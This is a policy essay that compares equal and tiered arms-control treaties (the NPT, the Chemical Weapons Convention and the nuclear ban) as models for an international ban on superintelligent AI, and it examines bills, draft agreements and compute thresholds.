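# Banning Superintelligence for Every State, or a Treaty of Haves and Have-Nots

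## Equal and unequal treaties: the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear ban

A treaty on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take either of two basic forms. A universal prohibition, or equal ban, applies its central prohibition to every party in the same terms, with no class of exempt states. A tiered treaty allows one class of parties what it forbids another. Governments have used both forms to control weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons for all its parties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 forbids nuclear weapons to most of its parties but lets five states keep them. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) of 2017 bans nuclear weapons for every party, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

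### Superintelligence, frontier AI and FLOP thresholds

Superintelligence means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A program that proves theorems no mathematician could prove does not qualify if people are still better at tasks such as negotiating a contract or running a company. Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence", in two words, for AI in general, so an American document on super intelligence may not concern the systems that a ban on superintelligence would forbid.

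Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems that exist at a given time, so a frontier system may be an ordinary product a few years later. A frontier state is one where developers build frontier AI, currently the United States and China. All other states are non-frontier states. A treaty banning superintelligence would forbid something that no state is known to have, whereas limits on frontier AI would apply to systems that companies already run and sell.

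Neither definition gives an inspector anything to count. Legislators have therefore turned to the computing work that goes into training, the process by which a developer adjusts a model until it performs well. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and a FLOP threshold is a legal limit on the total number of such operations used to train an AI system. For the large language models of recent years, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

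C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it imposes extra duties for such models. The example model is below that threshold, but training it on twice the data would put it above.

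The European figure triggers duties, but a treaty could use a similar figure as a ceiling. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips in a data centre and the hours they ran. But the operation count is only a rough guide to a system's ability. As methods improve, developers get more capable systems out of the same number of operations, so a fixed ceiling would permit increasingly capable AI unless the parties kept lowering it.

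### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT's structure depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states met this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first exploded a device in 1964. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and because the cutoff date has passed, none can join the privileged class even by building a weapon. Read literally, the definition would still count a state as a nuclear-weapon state after it had scrapped its last warhead.

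Article I of the NPT bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. It does not stop these states from keeping, improving or adding to their own weapons. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states renounce nuclear weapons. Under Article II, they undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.

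Inspection under Article III is just as one-sided. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The agreement must enter into force within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. The safeguards cover all "source or special fissionable material", chiefly uranium and plutonium, in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, and their sole purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons. The treaty requires no such agreement from the nuclear-weapon states. They share only the rule on exports, which bars every party from supplying fissionable material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply to the material.

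Two further articles apply to all parties and set out what the states without weapons received in return. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, provided that it keeps to Articles I and II. It also commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Under Article VI, each party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read Article VI as a duty to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as to hold them. Many non-nuclear-weapon states argue that the five nuclear-weapon states have neglected this duty.

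The NPT's drafters left its duration open. Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years to decide whether the treaty should continue, and in May 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The same article lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The NPT has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). It recognises five of the nine nuclear-armed states as such. The other four are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the nine had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to an AFP report carried by Geo News, *UN nuclear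 nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The parties review the treaty about every five years. The latest review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A final document needs unanimous approval, and the parties last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the conference president, Vietnam's ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the eight-page draft to the delegates because he judged that there was no consensus. He declined to say that any one state had blocked it, but he named one important cause, a sentence in paragraph 15 that read "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats who spoke anonymously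 said that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites.

By then the draft had already lost much of its substance. Geo News reported that negotiators had removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February 2026, and every expression of concern about North Korea's programme. Before the conference Viet had warned that the NPT might lose its credibility after another failure, and afterwards he called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". The outcome did not change any of the treaty's legal duties.

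### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC, in force since April 1997, has no equivalent of the 1967 cut-off. Under its first article, each party undertakes never under any circumstances to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. A party that has such weapons must destroy them and the plants that made them, however large its arsenal was when it joined.

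The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals by purpose more than by substance. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks, for example, can keep chlorine that would be illegal in a shell. States could therefore give up chemical weapons without giving up their chemical industries, although inspectors have to watch for industrial chemicals being diverted to weapons.

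*Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that administers the treaty, explains that verification starts with declarations, which each party must submit within 30 days of the Convention's entry into force for it. The declarations cover any weapons and weapon plants, and inspectors then visit the sites and watch the destruction. They also make routine visits to civilian factories that handle the chemicals on the Convention's lists. A party that suspects another of hiding something can request a challenge inspection, which the OPCW says can happen "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal. However, the inspected state may shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons while it gives access, and the OPCW's Executive Council can halt a frivolous request by a three-quarters vote. Still, the United States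 has to admit inspectors on the same terms as Uruguay, which is more than the NPT requires of any nuclear-weapon state.

The original deadline for destroying all chemical weapons was 2007, ten years after the Convention entered into force. Russia and the United States, which had declared by far the largest stockpiles, both missed it. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile only in July 2023. Nearly every state belongs to the Convention. Some parties, including Syria, have broken it, but none has held a legal right to the weapons.

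### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

The TPNW applies the same principle to nuclear weapons. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use them, or host those of another state. States adopted the text at the UN on 7 July 2017. The vote was 122 in favour (川崎, 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*), with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The nuclear-armed states had boycotted the negotiations. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that it was the first binding international instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons comprehensively (Africanews, 2026, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*).

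By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to a UN News Service report carried by allAfrica, *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they are a majority of the world's countries, but they include none of the nine nuclear-armed states (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks*, 2026). Some states that depend on an ally's nuclear weapons also stay out of the treaty. Japan sponsors a yearly General Assembly resolution for the abolition of nuclear weapons, which 148 countries supported on 3 December 2026, yet it did not attend the TPNW's review conference even as an observer, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Supporters expect the treaty to work partly by stigmatizing nuclear weapons, which could also influence states that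 have not joined.

A nuclear-armed state that decided to join the TPNW could disarm first, or join and then destroy its arsenal on a fixed timetable. According to 川崎, the parties are still discussing the institutions and techniques needed to verify the destruction. The CWC, by contrast, entered into force with its inspectorate and procedures already set out in detail. The TPNW has had no arsenal to inspect, and its parties have so far put much of their work into helping victims of nuclear use and testing and cleaning up contaminated land.

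The first TPNW review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 under a South African president, Xolisa Mabhongo, and was due to end on 4 December. It had not yet reported on 3 December, when *유엔 군축 고위대표 “북한 추가 핵실험 배제 못 해”…CTBT 비준·NPT 복귀 촉구*, by 조 of Voice of America, reported that the UN disarmament office could not yet tell whether the final document would mention North Korea. Delegates were also still discussing an international trust fund for victims and clean-up, according to the same report. South Africa has a particular standing to preside over such a meeting because it built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then destroyed them. Its foreign minister reminded reporters that it is the only country to have done so, according to Africanews.

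### Equality of obligation, of decision and of effect

Diplomats often call the NPT discriminatory and the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear ban equal. This description is fair but incomplete, because a treaty can be equal in some respects and unequal in others.

Obligations are equal when all parties have the same duties. One test is whether exchanging the names of any two parties would change either one's duties. Exchanging France and Brazil would change nothing in the CWC, but in the NPT it would give Brazil the right to an arsenal and require France to give one up. General wording does not guarantee equality. The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state names no country, but it covers only states that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other state can ever qualify. A treaty on AI could create the same inequality by exempting any state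 whose companies had passed a certain FLOP threshold before the day of signature.

Equality of decision concerns who votes, who can block a change, and who sits on the bodies that judge compliance. The NPT is more equal in this respect than its reputation suggests. Any party can withhold consensus at a review conference, and both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states have used that power. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2026 Iran, a non-nuclear-weapon state, could hold out against the United States on equal terms.

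Parties to the NPT do not have equal power to amend it. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, and under Article VIII that majority must include every nuclear-weapon state and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states therefore has a permanent veto over any amendment that would abolish its privilege, while other states have a veto only during their time on the Board. Under the CWC, any party can block an amendment, other than a technical change, by voting against it. Seats on the CWC's 41-member Executive Council are distributed less equally. They rotate within regions, but some in each region go as a rule to the states with the most significant chemical industries. The TPNW has no vetoes or reserved seats, and two-thirds of its parties can adopt an amendment.

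Equality of effect holds when a treaty's burdens and benefits are comparable across parties. It is the hardest of the three to establish because it depends on facts outside the text and on a judgment about which burdens count. Under the CWC, a state with no chemical weapons and little industry files a short declaration and gains protection from its neighbours' weapons. Russia and the United States gained the same protection but had a much larger financial burden, since they spent decades destroying their stockpiles. The loss of security can be greater for weaker states. A state with nuclear weapons gives up little of its power to deter attack when it renounces chemical ones, while a state without nuclear weapons may give up the strongest deterrent it could afford.

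Almost all parties to the TPNW were already non-nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, so the ban on possession added no new restriction for them. The treaty's heavier new duties are to assist victims and clean up contaminated land, and they fall first on the state where the damage is. Kazakhstan, a party to the treaty, therefore has these duties for the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, while Russia, the Soviet Union's successor, has not joined. A trust fund under discussion in New York would spread some of the cost.

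Although the NPT's obligations are the most unequal of the three treaties, the states that give up nuclear weapons can also benefit from it. A non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the bomb, but nearly all of its neighbours do too, and it may value their restraint more than having the bomb itself.

| Treaty | Obligation | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Unequal: five states may keep what the others renounce, and only the others must accept safeguards | Mixed: any party can block a final document, but each of the five has a permanent veto over amendments | Unequal: five states keep their arsenals, though all parties gain from slower proliferation |
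| CWC | Equal: one ban and one duty to destroy for all | Nearly equal: any party can block an amendment, but large chemical industries bring Council seats | Unequal: states with stockpiles bore most of the cost, and those without a nuclear deterrent gave up more security |
| TPNW | Equal: one ban for all | Equal: no vetoes or reserved seats | Unequal: contaminated states carry extra duties, while the ban on possession costs most parties little |

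These judgments compare a treaty's parties with one another and leave out states that haven't joined. That hardly matters for the CWC, which has almost universal membership, but it matters a great deal for the TPNW. Every party to the TPNW has renounced nuclear weapons, but nine states outside it have some 12,000 of them, so the world still has the two classes of state that the treaty was meant to abolish. The TPNW places no duty on any of these nine, while the NPT at least gives the five states it privileges a written duty to negotiate disarmament.

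## A prohibition that binds every state: the 2025 Statement and the proposals built on it

No state is known to have superintelligence, so a ban on it would not begin with a group of armed states outside it, as the nuclear ban did. The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and if there is "strong public buy-in".

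More than 800 public figures and AI experts had signed the Statement by the day of its release, according to The Nation (Thailand), in *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and five Nobel laureates. It also names Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The count later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. The signatories acted as individuals, so their signatures do not commit any government.

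The Statement names no treaty, no states and no body to enforce the prohibition. A single parliament could act on it by banning development in its own territory. That the prohibition applies equally to every state is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one, because the text forbids an activity and exempts nobody. The signatories' fears also support this interpretation, since a system that escaped human control would be dangerous wherever it was built. But a signatory could, without contradiction, favour a tiered treaty that let only the United States and China run the most powerful systems short of superintelligence.

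Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. On his account, it resembles a licensing rule with very strict requirements. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because its parties give up chemical weapons "under any circumstances" and no scientific finding would restore their right to them.

### The campaign and the bills

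Others have directed the Statement's demand at states. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators in Britain and the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, he argued that governments must prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower development, which in his view would do nothing about the threat of extinction. He would start with bilateral agreements and have the United States and its allies "prevent and deter" development everywhere else. His ban would eventually cover every state, but a few states would set it up and press it on the others.

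ControlAI also wrote a bill for the British parliament with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Under the published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops superintelligence would face up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The ban would bind the Crown, so government laboratories would not be exempt.

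Clause 32 of the draft supplies what the Statement lacks by obliging the home secretary to seek an international agreement under which other states would accept the rule Britain had already imposed on itself. The agreement should prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence "by all parties", provide for inspection, let other states join later and allow the parties to take measures that induce them to join.

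The bill has little chance of becoming law. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel counts more than 125 parliamentarians in a coalition behind ControlAI, but they support binding regulation of the most powerful AI, a weaker demand than a ban.

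Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the second reading, when MPs can first debate a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Five days after that date, Davies (2026) was still announcing the first debate on the subject in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill. At the end of November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The four guardrails listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban.

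In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, according to the AP report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve offending companies and confiscate their assets.

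The sponsors' press release, carried in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, adds that the United States would pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence anywhere. This is less specific than the British clause, because the release does not say that the agreements must impose the same duties on all parties. The American bill would still be more important if it passed, since it would bind the companies of a frontier state.

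Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Democrats won both chambers. Yassamin Ansari, a sponsor of the House version, urged her party to take up the pause and the ban on the first day of the new Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. The bill would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

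Canada's government has so far supported international oversight of AI without asking for a ban. In September 2026 it joined 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, in a statement on frontier AI. They proposed that UN members explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). On the same day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already called for a global "technology stability" body (CityNews, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). Such an institution could one day administer a ban or, equally well, a tiered treaty.

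### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Statement and describes what its prohibition could look like in practice. Under Article I of the draft, each party undertakes not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, and to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so.

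Because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, the draft sets cautious numerical limits:

- Training runs above 10²⁴ operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Runs below 10²² operations need no permission.
- Developers may give a model that predates the agreement no more than 10²³ operations of further training.

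The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use six times the training compute that the agreement allows. To stay within the limit, a developer could train a model of that size on at most about 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies in both frontier states have therefore already trained models on a scale that the agreement would forbid.

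Limits on hardware support the limits on training. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. A laboratory that stayed just below the hardware limit could run small experiments unmonitored, but it would need years to reach the prohibited scale.

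The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a system of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two years after the agreement was signed, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a system that would have needed 10²⁵ at signing. The parties would therefore have to stop their researchers from looking for better ways to train general AI, although work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

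These obligations are the same for every state. The United States and Brazil, for example, would have identical duties under the rules on training, chips and research. The cap may still affect countries that have not yet built frontier AI differently from those that have.

MIRI's draft gives all parties the same duties but puts two of them, the United States and China, in charge. They are the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, an arrangement that Scher and colleagues write reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". They expect the Council to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, but they want to keep the number of parties that must agree to a change small so that the agreement stays flexible. The draft also gives special support to the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance. Its main inequality is therefore in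 who makes decisions, whereas the NPT's is in the duties it assigns to states.

There are practical reasons for this arrangement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. No ban can work without these two states, and a council of nearly 200 states might be too slow to lower a threshold when training methods improved.

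But unequal control could undermine the equal duties. The parties can revise the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and a Coalition Technical Body can authorise AI work that the draft would otherwise presume to be aimed at superintelligence. If the two Council members controlled that body, they could approve a project of their own and refuse Brazil's without changing the wording of Article I. The drafters could prevent this without enlarging the Council by requiring every relaxation to apply to all parties at the same time.

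States that stay out would be worse off than any party. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. Parties would deny such chips to everyone else through export controls, and they could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions and, if necessary, other means of disrupting it. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention already refuse to supply certain chemicals to states outside it. An outsider could escape this treatment by joining with the same duties as everyone else, whereas no state can join the NPT's privileged class. However, a government that signs to keep its access to advanced chips has not consented very freely. Scher and colleagues expect some states to be reluctant and acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

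### Who would end the ban

An equal ban could also become unequal when it ends. The Statement's two conditions leave open which scientists must agree and which public must consent. The polling that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement covered only the United States, where 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. If Americans changed their minds, that would not show what people in India or Nigeria wanted.

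The two bills drop these conditions. The American ban would be permanent unless Congress repealed it, and ControlAI's draft has no clause on ending the British one. Scher and colleagues do list possible conditions, though they leave the details open. These include a field of safety research with a record of success over many years, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring.

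In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT, the TPNW and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, and no condition does well on all of them. In order of importance, the standards are whether a condition tracks the real risk, how much sovereignty it leaves to states, whether everyone can tell that it has been met, and whether it has worked before.

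If a treaty had no rule for ending the ban, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would require the consent of all parties to end it. This is the most equal arrangement, because every state would have the same veto. It is also the most rigid, because one government could keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, perhaps to extract payment for its vote.

The ban could also run for a fixed term, followed by a vote. The NPT set a precedent by leaving the 1995 decision on its extension to a majority of the parties. Everyone can tell when a term has expired, but the date may be unrelated to the risk. Finke warns that companies expecting the ban to lapse would spend its last years preparing to resume, and that interest groups would concentrate their lobbying on the vote.

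The parties could instead appoint a council of experts, which might estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years with and without the ban. Such an estimate would address the risk directly, but governments could disagree with it for non-scientific reasons. One might worry most about extinction and another about unemployment, and some would be more cautious than the council. Finke expects governments to regard such a verdict as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. The council could have the narrower task of judging whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems the parties agreed on beforehand, such as how to prove mathematically that a system meets given safety requirements.

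Finke recommends combining a ban for a fixed period with a new organisation, founded at the start, that would set the conditions for relaxing the ban afterwards. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Setting the conditions later is sensible when nobody yet knows what safe development would require, but it makes the choice of the organisation's members crucial. If the United States and China appointed them, the two states whose companies would gain most from resuming development would decide when to resume. If all parties voted equally, a majority without AI companies could block resumption until they were promised a share of the benefits.

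Both dangers would be reduced if ending the ban required a majority of all parties and the consent of each frontier state, similar to the NPT's rule for amendments. Neither group could then lift the ban alone.

### The problem of definition

A common objection is that superintelligence cannot be defined well enough to ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), discussing Sobel's bill, notes that even artificial intelligence has no universally accepted definition. A British minister told parliament in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, but that its possible development must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Those who want a ban do not agree on a definition either. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, which dates the American bill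 to 3 September, gives a different definition from the sponsors' later press release.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Statement (Future of Life Institute) | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Press release for the Statement (Hardin) | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks |
| American bill, early summary (MeriTalk) | AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so |
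| American bill, later release (Orlando Advocate) | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| British bill (ControlAI) | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |
| MIRI's agreement (Scher and colleagues) | AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |

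These differences would matter in court. Under the early American summary, a system that merely matched people at a broad range of tasks would be illegal, while under the later version it would have to surpass them. Definitions based on performance would also be of little use to an inspector, who could apply them with confidence only to a finished system, when what the ban was meant to prevent would already have happened.

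The British definition is based on what a system could do to the state, rather than on a comparison with human intelligence. In a treaty, however, this would create a new inequality. An AI system able to overwhelm the police and army of a small country might be unable to overwhelm those of the United States. If each party applied the test to its own security, the same system would be illegal in the small country and legal in the United States. A treaty would need a common standard, such as the danger to humanity in MIRI's definition.

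Supporters of a ban can reply that the law can forbid the steps that lead to superintelligence before it appears. ControlAI's draft lists three kinds of precursor: resources, which must include computing power; skills, which must include the ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction; and what it calls accelerants, which must include the automation of AI research. MIRI's agreement similarly presumes that unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector would only have to prove that someone had broken the limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked in much the same way for decades. Its inspectors work largely from lists of chemicals because purpose can be hard to prove.

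This reply answers the charge of vagueness, but it makes the ban much wider. The model gpt-oss-120B is about five times over MIRI's limit, though nobody thinks it is superintelligent. The British draft sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for building superintelligence, and the same maximum for deliberately pursuing automated AI research, even if the resulting system is harmless. Miotti insists that a ban would not affect AI for defence, science and economic competition. That would be true of a ban on superintelligence as the Statement defines it, but a ban that inspectors could enforce would also cap frontier AI, which companies already sell and armed forces want. Governments would have to decide whether to give that up as well.

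## Tiers of states: proposals for an AI nonproliferation treaty

A tiered treaty on AI would let a few frontier states continue developing frontier AI, while all other parties would promise not to. The drafters would have to decide which states belong in the upper tier, what the others give up, and what they receive in return.

Drafters could name the United States and China as the states with special status, or they could set a FLOP threshold with a cut-off date. The date would keep other states from qualifying later, as the NPT's 1967 date did. A threshold without a date would let other states qualify in theory, but only by first doing what the treaty forbade.

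The duties could follow the first three articles of the NPT. Non-frontier states would agree not to train models above a FLOP threshold, not to obtain the weights of such models, and to admit inspectors to their large data centres. Weights are the parameter values that result from training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Frontier states would agree not to supply these weights or large numbers of advanced chips, but the treaty would not limit their own training. MIRI's draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations for every party. In a tiered treaty, the same limit could bind Brazil while the United States trained models with a hundred times as many operations. In return, Brazil might be allowed to use frontier AI without possessing it, and perhaps receive money, technical help or protection.

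Two similar arrangements do not meet this definition. If all parties have the same ceiling but only American and Chinese companies can afford to approach it, the parties still have equal obligations, though the effects may be unequal. If frontier states merely refuse to export chips, they create tiers, but the other states have not committed to anything.

### The NPT+ club

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an arrangement called NPT+, in which a nonproliferation regime would limit development to a "club" of a few major powers. The plus sign stands for added agreements or norms that would govern how members used the technology. An economic programme would compensate everyone else. For AI, this could include access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that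 stays on the developer's computers.

The case for NPT+ is largely historical. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it is the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. They reach this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Scientists sometimes restrain themselves, as biologists did at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but professional disapproval is too weak when an invention could shift the balance of power or make its owner very rich. National standards work for matters such as privacy, where one country loses little if another is lax, but in a race each country can gain by cutting corners. That leaves agreements between states, and they find no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

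They examine several apparent exceptions:

- The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, but British analysts thought that such weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. The treaty has no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits the deployment of nuclear weapons in space. It does not restrict their development, which is harder to monitor and to reverse, and the superpowers had largely given up on such weapons when they signed.
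- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences while the technology was poor. The United States withdrew once it began to look viable.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is harder to reconcile with the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list the Convention as a precedent for international verification. But their claim includes a condition about substitutes, and it still holds because both countries kept nuclear weapons, which are a stronger deterrent. A state that gave up superintelligence would have no equally powerful substitute.

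However, the authors also mention that states could do without biological weapons because the weapons could harm the side that used them. People who want to ban superintelligence think it could harm its makers too, because it might escape their control. A government that agreed would have a reason to give it up even without a substitute. But if governments expected to keep control, they would lack that reason, and the historical record would then favour a treaty of haves and have-nots.

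NPT+ also needs less inspection than a general limit on development, because officials can track chips across borders more easily than they can monitor work inside a major power's laboratories. The authors suggest a ledger of all the chips used in certain kinds of training, or location trackers on the chips. Members of the club might disclose little more than their military doctrines. They would then not have to list their AI cyberweapons for an inspector, which may make those weapons useless.

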